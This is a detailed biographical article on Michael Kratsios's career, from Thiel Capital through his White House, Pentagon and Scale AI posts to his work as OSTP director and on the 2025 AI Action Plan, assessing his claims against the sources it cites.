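# The career of Michael Kratsios, from Thiel Capital to White House science adviser

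## Princeton, Peter Thiel's firms and the first White House post, 2004–2019

Michael Kratsios (born November 7, 1986) is an American technology policy official who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and is President Donald Trump's science adviser. The Milken Institute's *Michael Kratsios*, an official biography, lists him as the office's thirteenth director. He studied politics at Princeton, spent about seven years at Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel's investment firms, and joined the White House in March 2017 at age 30. His only previous government experience was an internship with a senator.

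He still held both posts in the autumn of 2026. On September 23 he attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI and international security. A month later, in a New York Times interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he argued that science is slowing down and that private companies should play a bigger part in it. Donovan (2026) replied in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* that the evidence for a slowdown is fairly weak.

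### The posts and who fills them

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the science office that earlier presidents kept at their own discretion. Its staff advise the president on science and technology, help the White House budget office set research priorities, and coordinate research across the departments. The president nominates the director, and the Senate votes on the nominee. The director has no direct authority over federal agencies or the budget office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019), so the director's influence depends heavily on access to the president.

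The science adviser's formal title is Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. The post needs no Senate vote, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. The adviser gives the president confidential advice and manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which the departments coordinate their science policy. Kratsios is also director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, but a president may give the two posts to different people or leave the advisership empty. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, argues that the two posts differ in more than name. Assistants to the president generally have closer access to him than other staff do, and past administrations have claimed that Congress cannot compel such close advisers to testify. The only court to directly address that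 claim rejected it.

The Chief Technology Officer of the United States (US CTO) handles technology policy inside the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The CTO is also an associate director of the office and needs Senate confirmation. Deputies to the CTO do not, so in 2017 the new administration could put a deputy to work at once while the senior posts were empty.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is an unpaid panel whose members mostly come from outside the federal government. Trump re-established it in January 2025 by an order published in the Federal Register (*President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025). It can have up to 24 members, and the president appoints the outside members without a Senate vote. The science adviser co-chairs the council with the president's special adviser for AI and crypto. As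 of April 2026, the co-chairs were Kratsios and the investor David Sacks (Zeitzer, *White House Announces New Members of President’s Council on Science and Technology*, 2026). Almost all of the first 13 members were current or former chief executives of large technology companies (Taylor, *White House Announces PCAST Members*, 2026).

### Princeton

Kratsios grew up in South Carolina and studied politics at Princeton from 2004 to 2008, graduating magna cum laude with an AB. As a student he interned for Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina senator (Braswell, 2025, *Michael Kratsios Nomination to Direct OSTP Sent to US Senate*).

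Kratsios finished his senior thesis, *Economics and Voting in the Third Hellenic Republic*, in April 2008. The Third Hellenic Republic is the Greek state since the fall of the military government in 1974. The thesis is a study of economic voting, a branch of political science based on the idea that voters reward governments for a good economy and punish them for a bad one. Kratsios studied the Greek electorate from 1985 to 2007, both as a whole and at the level of individual voters. National totals may show that governments lose votes when unemployment rises, but a researcher needs data on individuals to see whether the people who lost their jobs are the ones who switched sides. The thesis won Princeton's Hellenic Studies Senior Thesis Prize.

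He was also editor-in-chief and president of *Business Today*, a student-produced magazine. In the questionnaire he filed with the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, he listed himself as a trustee of the magazine's foundation from 2007 to 2017 and again from 2021 to 2025.

### Clarium and Thiel Capital

The same questionnaire has the fullest public list of his early jobs. Several overlap because he held posts at more than one of Thiel's firms at a time.

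| Dates | Post | Firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009–2010 | Analyst | Barclays Investment Bank |
| 2010 | Analyst | Lyford Group International |
| 2010–2011 | Associate | Clarium Capital Management |
| 2011–2014 | Chief compliance officer | Clarium Capital Management |
| 2012–2014 | Chief compliance officer | Thiel Capital and Thiel Macro |
| 2014–2015 | Chief financial officer | Clarium Capital Management |
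| 2014–2017 | Principal and chief of staff | Thiel Capital |

The résumé he attached differs slightly from the questionnaire. He dates Barclays to the summer of 2007 and to 2008–2009, and lists both senior Clarium titles for all of 2010–2015. In the questionnaire, he started at Clarium as an associate and became finance chief only in 2014. The questionnaire is the better guide to when he held each job.

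Clarium, Thiel's hedge fund, was a "global macro" fund of about $1 billion, according to Kratsios. These funds bet on broad movements in the world economy, such as changes in currencies, interest rates and commodity prices, more than on the merits of single companies. Clarium was registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of investment firms, which requires registered firms to have a chief compliance officer. This officer writes the firm's internal rules, checks that staff follow them on matters such as personal trading and what the firm tells investors, and deals with the regulator. The chief financial officer keeps the accounts and reports on them. Neither job normally involves choosing investments.

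Kratsios was chief of staff at Thiel Capital, Thiel's own investment firm, where he worked across venture capital funds, hedge funds and a philanthropic organization. By his account, he oversaw the investment subsidiaries and "all initiatives involving Mr. Thiel", and he invested in and advised technology companies.

News stories usually call Kratsios Thiel's former chief of staff, a job he held for his last three years with Thiel. For about three years before that, his main job was making sure Thiel's funds complied with their regulator's rules, so his first experience of regulation was at firms subject to it. He knew technology companies as an investor's deputy, and had not built products or done research at one. Critics of his appointment emphasized this, and did so again in 2025, when his lack of a science degree became an issue.

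In 2010, Kratsios was a visiting scholar at the School of Economics and Management of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that he had also been an instructor there, and that in 2016 he helped Thiel teach a two-week course at the university.

### Deputy in an empty office

Thiel was Trump's most prominent backer in the technology industry in 2016. After the election he worked on Trump's transition team and hired Kratsios to help. In March 2017 Kratsios became deputy US chief technology officer. That November, CBS News' *Donald Trump's science office is a ghost town* attributed the appointment to his connection with Thiel. It is hard to explain otherwise how a 30-year-old with no record in public policy got the post.

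When Kratsios arrived at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), its staff was shrinking quickly, and most of those who had served under President Obama had already found other work. The transition team had not contacted OSTP's leaders until a week before the inauguration, when the real estate developer Reed Cordish visited alone for an hour at most. John Holdren, the physicist who had run the office under Obama, told CBS News that his staff handed over a transition book of more than 100 chapters and never heard back.

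By the end of March the CTO's team had gone from 24 people to one, according to The New York Times' *Trump Leaves Science Jobs Vacant, Troubling Critics* (2017). Kratsios was the only new hire. Vice obtained a staff list from the same week and counted more than 70 empty positions out of roughly 114. Staff counts for OSTP vary, partly because some leave out the many people it borrows from other agencies and universities. But the office clearly shrank, from about 135 people at its largest under Obama to 45 under Trump in November 2017.

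It is less clear whether anyone planned this. A White House official told The New York Times that it was a matter of timing and that a new staff was on its way. But some conservatives wanted the office gone. James Jay Carafano, an adviser to the transition, had argued in a Heritage Foundation report that the office's abilities were "largely redundant", since the agencies have their own scientists. Trump told Fox News that many vacant government jobs were unnecessary and that he did not want to fill them.

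The OSTP directorship stayed empty for almost two years. Waldman (2018) wrote in *Will Trump name a scientist?*, published in E&E News in February 2018, that a job once held by leading scientists had fallen to Kratsios, a 31-year-old politics graduate. Scientific American's reprint, *Trump's Science Advisor, Age 31, Has a Political Science Degree*, called him the "de facto leader". But a White House official told Waldman that a "triumvirate" of Kratsios, deputy chief of staff Ted Wackler and general counsel Rachael Leonard was running OSTP. Lists of OSTP's directors give Wackler as the acting head for the period.

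Both accounts can be true, because Wackler and Leonard had the administrative and legal posts, which left policy, and technology policy above all, to Kratsios. He appears to have done a director's work. In August 2017 he and Mick Mulvaney, the budget director, issued the annual memorandum on research priorities that OSTP and the budget office jointly send to the agencies. He also led the American delegations to meetings of G7 and G20 technology ministers, according to an archived White House biography.

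Kratsios had unusual freedom for a deputy, but his office had lost much of its standing. The New York Times found that nobody from OSTP, including Kratsios, regularly took part in Trump's daily briefings, although the office's staff had done so under Obama. Neal Lane, science adviser to President Clinton, told Waldman that the president needed someone he trusted who could sort through competing scientific claims in a crisis, and that there was "nobody like that".

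Former staff told CBS News that Kratsios was a micromanager whose control stifled the few career employees who remained, and that he wanted the CTO post for himself. One said he "comes from the tech community" but "is not a technologist", which was correct about his training. The remarks about his manner deserve some caution because the sources were unnamed and many of the people CBS News spoke to had served under Obama.

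On August 1, 2018, Trump chose Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist with long ties to the National Science Foundation, to lead the White House science office. Thomas and Ambrose (2018) reported in *Trump Picks Meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier to Lead White House Science Office* that the choice was popular among scientists. The Senate confirmed Droegemeier in January 2019, but Trump did not give him the title of science adviser, and Kratsios remained responsible for technology.

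### The argument over an AI plan

At first AI was not a large part of the job. The list of speeches in Kratsios's Senate questionnaire includes a high-school science contest, drones and health innovation for 2017, but no event with AI in its title before May 2018. In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, the treasury secretary, said that machines displacing workers was "not even on our radar screen", though he later explained that he had meant robots like R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. When CBS News asked in November 2017 who was working on AI at OSTP, a White House official pointed to one policy lead.

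In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and build an industry worth $150 billion. Metz (2018), in *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, observed that the plan closely resembled reports that Obama's OSTP had released at the end of 2016, and that experts in American companies and universities thought the Trump White House had done little to follow up on those reports. "We are still waiting on the White House to provide some direction," said Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google. The complaint also came from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, where Pethokoukis wrote *Trump is MIA on AI*. He wanted light regulation, but also more science funding, more immigration and a revival of the Obama plan.

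Metz reported that Kratsios was "adamant" the concerns were unfounded. Kratsios answered them more fully on May 10, 2018, when he hosted the White House summit on AI for American industry. *Which Countries Will Win the Global AI Race?* (Radu, 2018) quotes him telling the executives and researchers there, "We cannot be passive." He promised that the administration would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", O'Brien (2018) reported for the Associated Press. Bloomberg News reported that he assured companies, including Google and Goldman Sachs, that the government would not regulate AI heavily.

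The White House also announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that month. The committee, which sat under the NSTC, was made up of senior federal research officials and was meant to get the agencies that fund AI research to work toward common priorities. Radu wrongly described it as a committee of academics and industry experts.

A strategy followed in February 2019. Kratsios made the case for one in *WIRED* that month, and on February 11 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which created the American AI Initiative. In it he directed the agencies to do several things:

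- Agencies that fund research were to treat AI as a priority in their budgets and programs.
- Agencies were to look for government data and AI models that they could open to outside researchers, and some were to give AI projects better access to federal computers.
- The budget office, working with OSTP and other White House offices, had 180 days to draft guidance on how agencies should regulate uses of AI, including ways to lower barriers to its use.
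- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement and standards laboratory, had the same 180 days to plan the government's part in setting technical standards for AI.
- Agencies with fellowship and training programs were to favor AI and related skills.

The Select Committee was to coordinate all this. It is difficult to say how much of it was Kratsios's own work. He writes in his résumé that he "architected" the country's first national AI strategy, and as the senior technology official in OSTP he was the natural person to lead it. But that is his own account, and many people help shape an executive order.

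The order answered the complaint that there was no plan, but it did not provide the new money that some critics wanted. Agencies had to fund the work from their existing budgets. In September 2019, Kratsios said that agencies planned to spend $1 billion on non-defense AI research in the next fiscal year (TechNode, 2019). CBS News had put federal research spending on "AI-related technologies" at about $1.2 billion for 2016. The two figures cover different things, so comparing them does not show whether spending rose or fell.

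Kratsios gave a more basic reply in the same speech. He thought people paid too much attention to the gap in government spending between the United States and China, and he called China's budget figures "aspirational" and "cryptic". He put more weight on companies. The United States had about 2,000 AI companies, he said, and 17 of the world's 32 AI "unicorns" (private firms worth at least $1 billion), while the Chinese government was picking winners. If the American lead rests on private firms, then a government plan mostly consists of funding research and leaving companies alone. Pethokoukis also wanted light regulation, but he asked for more science investment and more immigrants too. Metz had written in 2018 that the American lead was starting to dwindle and that important research was already moving abroad, partly because of fears that the administration would let in fewer immigrant engineers.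 A count of companies in 2019 is little evidence of whether the lead was shrinking, because it measures the lead at only one moment.

In May 2019 Kratsios led the American delegation to the annual ministerial meeting in Paris of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. There, 42 countries, including the United States, adopted the OECD principles on AI. They agreed that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results, and be secure and safe throughout its life. They also agreed that organizations that build and run AI systems should be accountable for how those systems work. The countries adopted recommendations for governments as well, including on research funding and worker training.

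In 2025 Kratsios told the Senate that he had "helped shape" these guidelines, which he called the first agreed between governments. They were easy to accept for an administration that had promised industry light regulation, because they are not legally binding, set up no regulator, and let each country decide how to apply them. The Senate confirmed Kratsios as US CTO on August 1, 2019, ten weeks after the Paris meeting.

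## US chief technology officer, Pentagon research chief and Scale AI executive, 2019–2024

### Confirmation as chief technology officer

Trump announced in March 2019 that he would nominate Kratsios as US chief technology officer, and formally did so on April 4. His nomination hearing took place on July 24, according to the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the National Transportation Safety Board, Federal Maritime Commission* (2023). Kratsios gave the date as July 17 in his 2025 questionnaire for the committee, apparently by mistake.

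Kratsios was one of seven nominees that morning and had five minutes to speak. He told the senators that in Silicon Valley, decisions to invest in startups had too often depended on red tape or regulatory uncertainty, and he promised "flexible policies that unleash innovation while balancing safety". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, welcomed him but pointed out that the administration kept asking Congress to cut non-defense science.

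In written questions afterwards, Cantwell noted that Kratsios, unlike earlier CTOs, had no scientific or technical background, and asked how he would compensate. He replied that he had spent his career "advising and investing in technology companies" and had seen what an emerging technology needs to succeed. This left out the compliance and finance jobs that took up much of his time with Thiel, and it addressed how regulation affects companies rather than the technical knowledge Cantwell had asked about. He gave a stronger answer when she asked whose advice he would seek, citing the specialists on his staff and the outside experts his office had brought in.

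Cantwell also asked what the White House had learned about workers displaced by automation. Kratsios listed apprenticeships, retraining and science education, but offered no findings about displacement.

The Senate confirmed Kratsios by unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objected and there was no recorded vote. He was the fourth US CTO and the first under Trump, who had been in office for two and a half years.

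### The 2020 principles for regulating AI

The budget office's guidance on regulating AI, due in August 2019 under the American AI Initiative, came out as a draft in January 2020. Kratsios writes in his résumé that he "issued the world's first AI regulatory guidance", but the memorandum carried the name of Russell Vought, the acting budget director, and several White House offices contributed to it. Kratsios's most visible role was presenting and defending it, starting that month at the CES technology show in Las Vegas.

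*Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) told federal agencies how to decide whether to write rules for AI in their own fields, but did not regulate AI directly. An agency first had to decide that federal regulation was necessary. It also had to assess how a rule would affect innovation and growth, compare an AI system, including its errors, with whatever it would replace, and consider what would be lost by not using AI at all. An agency could use its own powers to address state laws that were inconsistent or burdensome enough to prevent a national market, but it should consider leaving them alone if a uniform national standard was not essential.

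There were ten principles. Most concerned the way agencies make rules, such as public participation, the quality of evidence, weighing of costs and benefits, and coordination between agencies. Three dealt with fairness, transparency and safety:

- On fairness, agencies were to consider whether an AI system could produce discriminatory results, and also whether it might discriminate less than the existing process.
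- On transparency, they might require companies to tell people when AI is in use, but they were to look carefully at whether existing rules were already enough.
- On safety, they were to encourage developers to consider safety and security from design through to operation. They were to pay particular attention to protecting the information that AI systems handle and to stopping "bad actors" from exploiting weaknesses.

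These are matters to consider, and they set no minimum standard for AI systems. Vought wrote that it was "not necessary to mitigate every foreseeable risk", and that agencies should distinguish acceptable risks from those where the expected harm exceeded the expected benefit. Even then, instead of issuing a rule, an agency could publish guidance, run a pilot program with exemptions from existing regulations, or rely on voluntary standards written by industry and others.

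Vought limited the guidance to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. He excluded "general" AI, which could work across many fields at or above human level or improve its own abilities, calling it "more theoretical". The guidance also did not cover the government's own use of AI.

Kratsios chose a different emphasis in a January 7 article for Bloomberg, which the White House republished as *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020). It opens with public unease about data privacy, big technology companies and authoritarian governments. He called the choice between adopting AI and following one's conscience "a false choice", and promised that the principles would help the country deal with AI's technical and ethical problems. Someone who read only the article might expect more protection than the memorandum contains. In WIRED's *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating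 AI*, Knight (2020) wrote that the principles called for as little government interference as possible and might even deter regulation.

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, complained instead that the administration's commitment to American competitiveness in AI was inadequate. He made the criticism in a letter to Kratsios about the principles, and his office publicized the letter in *Bennet Criticizes Trump Administration’s Lack of Seriousness to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2020).

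FedScoop (2020) reported that the final version appeared in November 2020, about 15 months after the deadline. Kratsios said that with it the United States was "taking the lead to set the regulatory rules of the road". The administration had two months left by then, so the next one would be responsible for making sure agencies followed the guidance.

### The dispute with Europe

The European Union published a white paper on AI regulation on February 19, 2020. Kratsios criticized it the next day at an event recorded in the Hudson Institute's *America's Global Tech Leadership* (2020). Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe’s AI Principles Clumsy* (2020) quotes him as saying that the white paper "clumsily attempts to bucket" AI technologies as high-risk or not. He said a designated body would classify them, and the EU would regulate the high-risk technologies strictly and the others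 hardly at all.

Kratsios preferred "a spectrum" of AI regulation, with heavy scrutiny for some uses, which he said the United States was prepared to give, and little or none for many others. He also thought rules should depend on the sector, since a drone and a medical diagnostic tool can go wrong in very different ways.

Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software industry group, told Nextgov that Kratsios might be reading too much into the paper, which was a basis for discussion and created no regulatory framework. Cooper said both governments were basing their approaches on risk and the two categories were not unusual. The Food and Drug Administration already had special procedures for software in medical devices because of the risks. Agustin Huerta of Globant, a technology services company, criticized the American approach more harshly, saying it focused too much on leading the industry and too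 little on protecting people from bias. He also thought the United States could not regulate AI well without stronger data laws.

Cooper's example weakens the contrast Kratsios drew, because American regulators also sort products by risk. The bigger difference was that the European plan, as Kratsios described it, imposed strict rules on anything labeled high-risk, while the American guidance let each agency decide what rules to impose, if any.

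Kratsios wanted the United States and Europe to share common AI rules, on roughly American terms. According to Digital Liberty, an advocacy group, he warned that the "balkanization" of AI rules would help China gain ground. In a speech on cooperation with Europe, reported by MeriTalk, he said that democracies could stay true to their values without "preemptive, overly-burdensome, and innovation-killing regulations".

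### Rules for the government's own AI

The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), issued by Trump on December 3, set principles for federal agencies that design, buy or use AI. Among other requirements, their systems had to be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored, according to govCDOiq's summary, *EO 13960 Promoting the Use of Trustworthy AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies also had to inventory their AI uses, a modest duty but one that is easier to check than an instruction to "consider" fairness.

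The principles did not apply to defense and national security, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Executive Order 13960 Establishes Government-wide Principles for its Use of AI* (2020). They therefore did not cover military AI research, which Kratsios was by then supervising at the Pentagon.

### Research money

Kratsios told the Senate in 2025 that he had helped secure "a historic doubling of Federal AI and quantum research funding". He had made a weaker claim two years earlier in his written testimony to the House of Representatives, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (Kratsios, 2023), saying that the Trump administration "committed to doubling" federal AI research spending. As evidence, he cited a February 2020 Wall Street Journal story headlined "Trump Wants to Double Spending on AI, Quantum Computing".

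That headline describes a request, and Congress decides what agencies get. Kratsios listed an August 2020 Fortune story in his questionnaire about a plan to raise the funding by 30% in 2021. Agencies had planned about $1 billion for non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2020, so doubling that would mean about $2 billion for AI alone. Kratsios gave no starting year and no later spending figure. His sources support the claim that the administration proposed a doubling, but not that it secured one.

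In August 2020 the White House announced over $1 billion for a network of AI and quantum research institutes, an effort Kratsios says he "spearheaded". He also says he co-founded the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, announced in March 2020, through which government and private partners gave researchers studying the disease access to supercomputers.

### Acting research chief at the Pentagon

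On July 13, 2020, Kratsios became acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. He remained CTO and held both posts until the administration ended on January 20, 2021. His predecessor at the Pentagon, Michael Griffin, was an engineer who had run NASA.

The under secretary is the Defense Department's chief technology officer and is responsible for its research, development and prototyping, according to CSET's *U.S. Tech Leadership in an Era of Competition*, a page on Kratsios's first public appearance in the role. Kratsios puts the budget at about $60 billion, which he calls the largest research and development budget of any single organization in the world. The organization had about 10,000 people by his count, far more than the policy team he ran in the White House, and included the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Missile Defense Agency and the department's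 laboratories.

In October 2020 the department announced $600 million for experiments with 5G mobile networks at five military sites. Kratsios's résumé calls this the world's largest full-scale 5G test. In December, Australia and the United States announced a joint program on hypersonic flight, which is faster than five times the speed of sound. He listed news reports on both in his questionnaire. But he supervised this work for only six months, and military research programs usually take years to plan and carry out. There is little evidence of how much of it he shaped.

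The Senate unanimously confirmed Kratsios only as CTO, though some later biographies mention the confirmation together with the Pentagon job, as if it covered both. It mattered for the second job because federal law lets a president temporarily fill a vacancy of this kind with an official whom the Senate has confirmed for another post. Kratsios keeps the confirmation and the Pentagon job separate in his 2025 questionnaire. The attached résumé dates his time as CTO from 2017, although he was a deputy until August 2019.

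### Scale AI

In March 2021, Kratsios joined Scale AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2016. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that the company had hired him as head of strategy. His title was managing director.

Scale sold services to companies that build AI models. In 2023, Kratsios told the House that Scale fine-tuned, red-teamed or tested "nearly all of the leading frontier large language models". Fine-tuning means training a general model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often written or graded by people, to make it better at particular tasks or more careful in its answers. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Kratsios named OpenAI and Meta as customers. He also named the Army and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, but did not describe the products they bought.

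He worked on the business side of Scale. According to his résumé, he led strategy and global affairs, and oversaw sales to businesses and governments, expansion abroad and dealings with policymakers. By his account, he was "part of a team" that took Scale to a valuation of nearly $14 billion in under four years, while its workforce grew considerably. The valuation is weak evidence of what any one executive contributed. But the job gave him several years inside a company that worked on AI models, experience he had lacked in 2017.

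Kratsios's own papers conflict on when he left Scale. He twice gives January 17, 2024, in the questionnaire, but his job list and résumé both show him there until 2025. The later year is more likely, since he wrote in early 2025 that he had worked at Scale "for the past four years".

Kratsios joined the board of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, in 2023 and became a visiting fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2024. He also donated to the Senate and later House campaigns of Blake Masters, a former colleague at Thiel's firms.

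### Testimony on AI risk, October 2023

On October 18, 2023, Kratsios testified at a joint hearing of two House science subcommittees. The House Science Committee's *Joint Oversight & Investigations and Research & Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) also lists as a witness Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that January.

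Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Congress was considering how to respond to large language models. Kratsios called the models a turning point but said the country had faced the risks of AI before. He credited work done under Obama, Trump and Biden, and asked lawmakers to build on it.

His first request was that agencies carry out the laws and orders already in force. He cited a Stanford study which found that agencies had met fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements from one AI law and two executive orders. The budget office still had not published the required guidance for agencies on using and buying AI. The criticism was fair, but the delays had begun while Kratsios was CTO, when the budget office missed its deadline for the regulatory principles by more than a year.

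He repeated his 2020 position that regulation should depend on the use and the sector, with stricter testing where more is at stake. An AI tool for medical diagnosis, in his view, should undergo FDA testing that is much more rigorous than the testing of software that recommends movies. He quoted the 2020 guidance on acceptable and unacceptable risks and said it "remains fair and appropriate".

This is harder to accept for large language models than for the systems Vought had in mind. A single model can draft a contract, write software and answer medical questions, so it does not belong to any one sector. In the 2020 draft, Vought had expressly excluded AI that could work across many fields. If regulators look only at particular uses, it is unclear who should test the underlying model before it goes into thousands of products.

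Kratsios suggested that the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and experts in many sciences, could be "a natural home" for government work on assessing the risks of frontier models. So he accepted that some risks come from the model itself and that the government should study them, but he did not ask Congress to make these assessments compulsory, require licenses or create a new regulator. The Biden administration soon gave the job of testing advanced models to a new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department instead.

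He acknowledged that standards for testing these models were "still a technical work in progress", which companies were developing in groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and ML Commons. Scale had published its own method, which combined automated checks with human judgment. He also described an event in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, where more than 2,000 people tried to break eight leading language models on a platform that Scale built. He wanted the US government to bring companies and researchers together on standards and to lead the international bodies that set them, so that authoritarian governments would not lead them instead.

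Kratsios asked Congress to establish and fund the National AI Research Resource, a planned shared service that would give researchers computing power and good data.

Scale had a commercial interest in much of this advice, since it sold testing and a policy built on testing would bring it customers. That does not make the advice wrong. Kratsios had favored rules based on risk and sector before he joined the company, and testing is an obvious part of any such system. In 2023 he gave testing more weight. MeriTalk reported that the witnesses generally praised the government's groundwork on AI and called for more.

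### Writing on Chinese technology

Kratsios published three articles about China while at Scale. In November 2022 he wrote "U.S. State and Local Governments Still Buy Banned Chinese Tech" for *Foreign Policy*. The title refers to a gap in American policy. Federal restrictions on companies such as Huawei did not stop a town or school district from buying their equipment. He also listed a Fox News story from the previous week about a report that hundreds of state and local bodies were exposed to Chinese espionage through such purchases.

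The other two came out in the late summer of 2023. "End The STA: Stop Helping China Steal", in *The American Conservative*, called for dropping the Science and Technology Agreement, under which the US and Chinese governments had cooperated on research since 1979. The agreement was due for renewal the month the article appeared. Three weeks later, he argued in *Newsweek* that China posed a security threat at American ports.

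As CTO, Kratsios had mostly talked about China as a competitor the United States had to stay ahead of and a supplier it should avoid. By 2023 he was also arguing against scientific cooperation between the two governments. The day after his House testimony, he told Fox Business that the United States had to act "very carefully" to keep China from stealing its AI strategy.

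## Confirmation and first year as director of OSTP, from December 2024

### Nomination and votes

On December 22, 2024, Trump announced on Truth Social that he would nominate Kratsios as director of OSTP and make him science adviser, a title Kelvin Droegemeier had never held. Physics World reported that scientists welcomed the choice more than some of Trump's other nominations. An association of public research universities was "enthusiastic" about Kratsios and about Lynne Parker, a computer scientist whom Trump picked as PCAST's executive director and Kratsios's counselor.

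Kratsios was the first nominee for director without a doctorate, and his only degree was in politics. Science policy experts cited in SEJ's *Why Trump Picked a Science Adviser Who Isn’t a Scientist* still considered him an attractive candidate because of his wide experience in technology policy and management. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s science adviser pick pivots agenda’s focus away from climate* (2025) made a similar case in late January, the week a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sent shares in the chip designer Nvidia down about 17%.

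Kratsios's lack of a doctorate matters more for advising the president than for running OSTP. Running the office mostly means coordinating agencies and managing specialists, which he had done. But a science adviser also has to tell the president whom to believe when experts disagree, for example about a pandemic. Neal Lane had worried in 2018 that Trump had nobody who could do that, and Kratsios's training did not especially prepare him for it.

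In his questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, Kratsios cited his four years leading OSTP's technology work, his supervision of the Pentagon's research, and his time at Scale AI, which he said would help him "bridge the gap between government and industry". He named staffing as one of the office's three main challenges, because the president's policies needed "independent, expert judgment". The other two were keeping the American lead in technologies such as AI and making sure that all Americans benefited from them, which he said would require deregulation in some areas.

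At his hearing on February 25, 2025, senators asked about freeing up radio spectrum for commercial use. Kratsios said OSTP's scientists and technologists should help solve the technical problems (Axios, 2025). He also called it "common sense" to review agencies for cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort (Axios, 2025). He would not commit to honoring existing agreements under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and deferred to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The American Institute of Physics reported that he wanted the government to support the measurement science needed to test AI models.

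The Federation of American Scientists was encouraged by the hearing, but warned in a statement the next day that giving up basic federal research funding would harm the country.

The committee approved him by 24 votes to 4 on March 12 (Brugger, 2025, *Trump science adviser nominee clears committee*). The full Senate confirmed him on March 25 by 74 to 25, which was less support than the unanimous consent he received in 2019 but still unusual for a Trump nominee. The same day, the Senate confirmed the new head of the Food and Drug Administration by only 56 to 44 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2025, *Tuesday, March 25, 2025*).

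### Scale AI shares and industry ties

Kratsios told the Senate Commerce Committee that he held bitcoin, ethereum, and equity and options in Scale AI. He promised to divest them if the Senate confirmed him, and to stay out of decisions as his ethics agreement required. He kept retirement accounts from Scale and Thiel Capital, but neither firm was still contributing to them. He also disclosed that he was a defendant in a proposed class action from December 2024 against a former employer he did not name. The plaintiffs made claims under California labor law about their status as independent contractors.

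The committee asked Kratsios to list any activity in the past ten years aimed at influencing legislation or public policy, and he wrote "None". Yet he had asked Congress in 2023 to fund a national AI research service, and according to his résumé, he oversaw Scale's dealings with policymakers. In the same question, the committee asked for the names of clients, so he may have thought it was about paid lobbying.

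The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks officials' ties to industry, put Kratsios in a series on "AI villains" in July 2026. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists Scale's lobbying expenses, which rose from $340,000 in 2021 to $1.17 million in 2022, then fell to $860,000 in both 2023 and 2024. The group also counts seven Defense Department contracts for Scale in Trump's second term, worth $12.3 million in total, and complains that PCAST consists almost entirely of technology executives and investors.

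None of this shows that Kratsios did Scale a favor. The contracts came from a department he no longer worked for, and they were small for a company of Scale's size. The group does not say whether he sold his shares, and its post includes no reply from him. His promises to the Senate address the concern that he might profit from his own decisions, but they cannot address the broader concern that a man who spent his private career with technology investors and an AI company will tend to see policy as the industry does.

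### The AI Action Plan

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. On January 23, 2025, he ordered a new plan from Kratsios, AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and the national security adviser. Kratsios described the work a week after the plan's release at an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, transcribed as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). His office had asked the public for ideas and received about 10,000 responses, some from Hollywood stars. He said the name "action plan" was deliberate, because agencies were meant to start work as soon as possible.

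The White House published the plan on July 23. It is about 30 pages long and has three pillars:

- **Innovation.** The government should remove rules that hold AI back, fund research, and encourage the use of AI in science, industry and its own offices. Agencies should set up regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules, and should keep AI money from states whose AI laws are too restrictive.
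- **Infrastructure.** Data centers and power plants should get permits faster, partly through exemptions from full environmental review. The government should also train more of the electricians and other tradespeople who build them.
- **International diplomacy and security.** The United States should sell allies a complete "stack" of American chips, models and applications, while keeping the most advanced chips out of China and enforcing its export controls better.

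Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on data center permits, AI exports and what he called "woke AI".

The export program is the part of the plan most clearly connected to Kratsios's earlier work. As US CTO he had tried to persuade foreign ministers to remove Huawei's equipment from their telephone networks, but found that the West had no package to offer instead. This time, he told CSIS, the United States had the better product. He wanted to help countries buy it with loans from federal development banks, which were more used to financing ports and aircraft. Two weeks after the plan came out, he presented the idea to Asian and Pacific ministers in South Korea, in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025).

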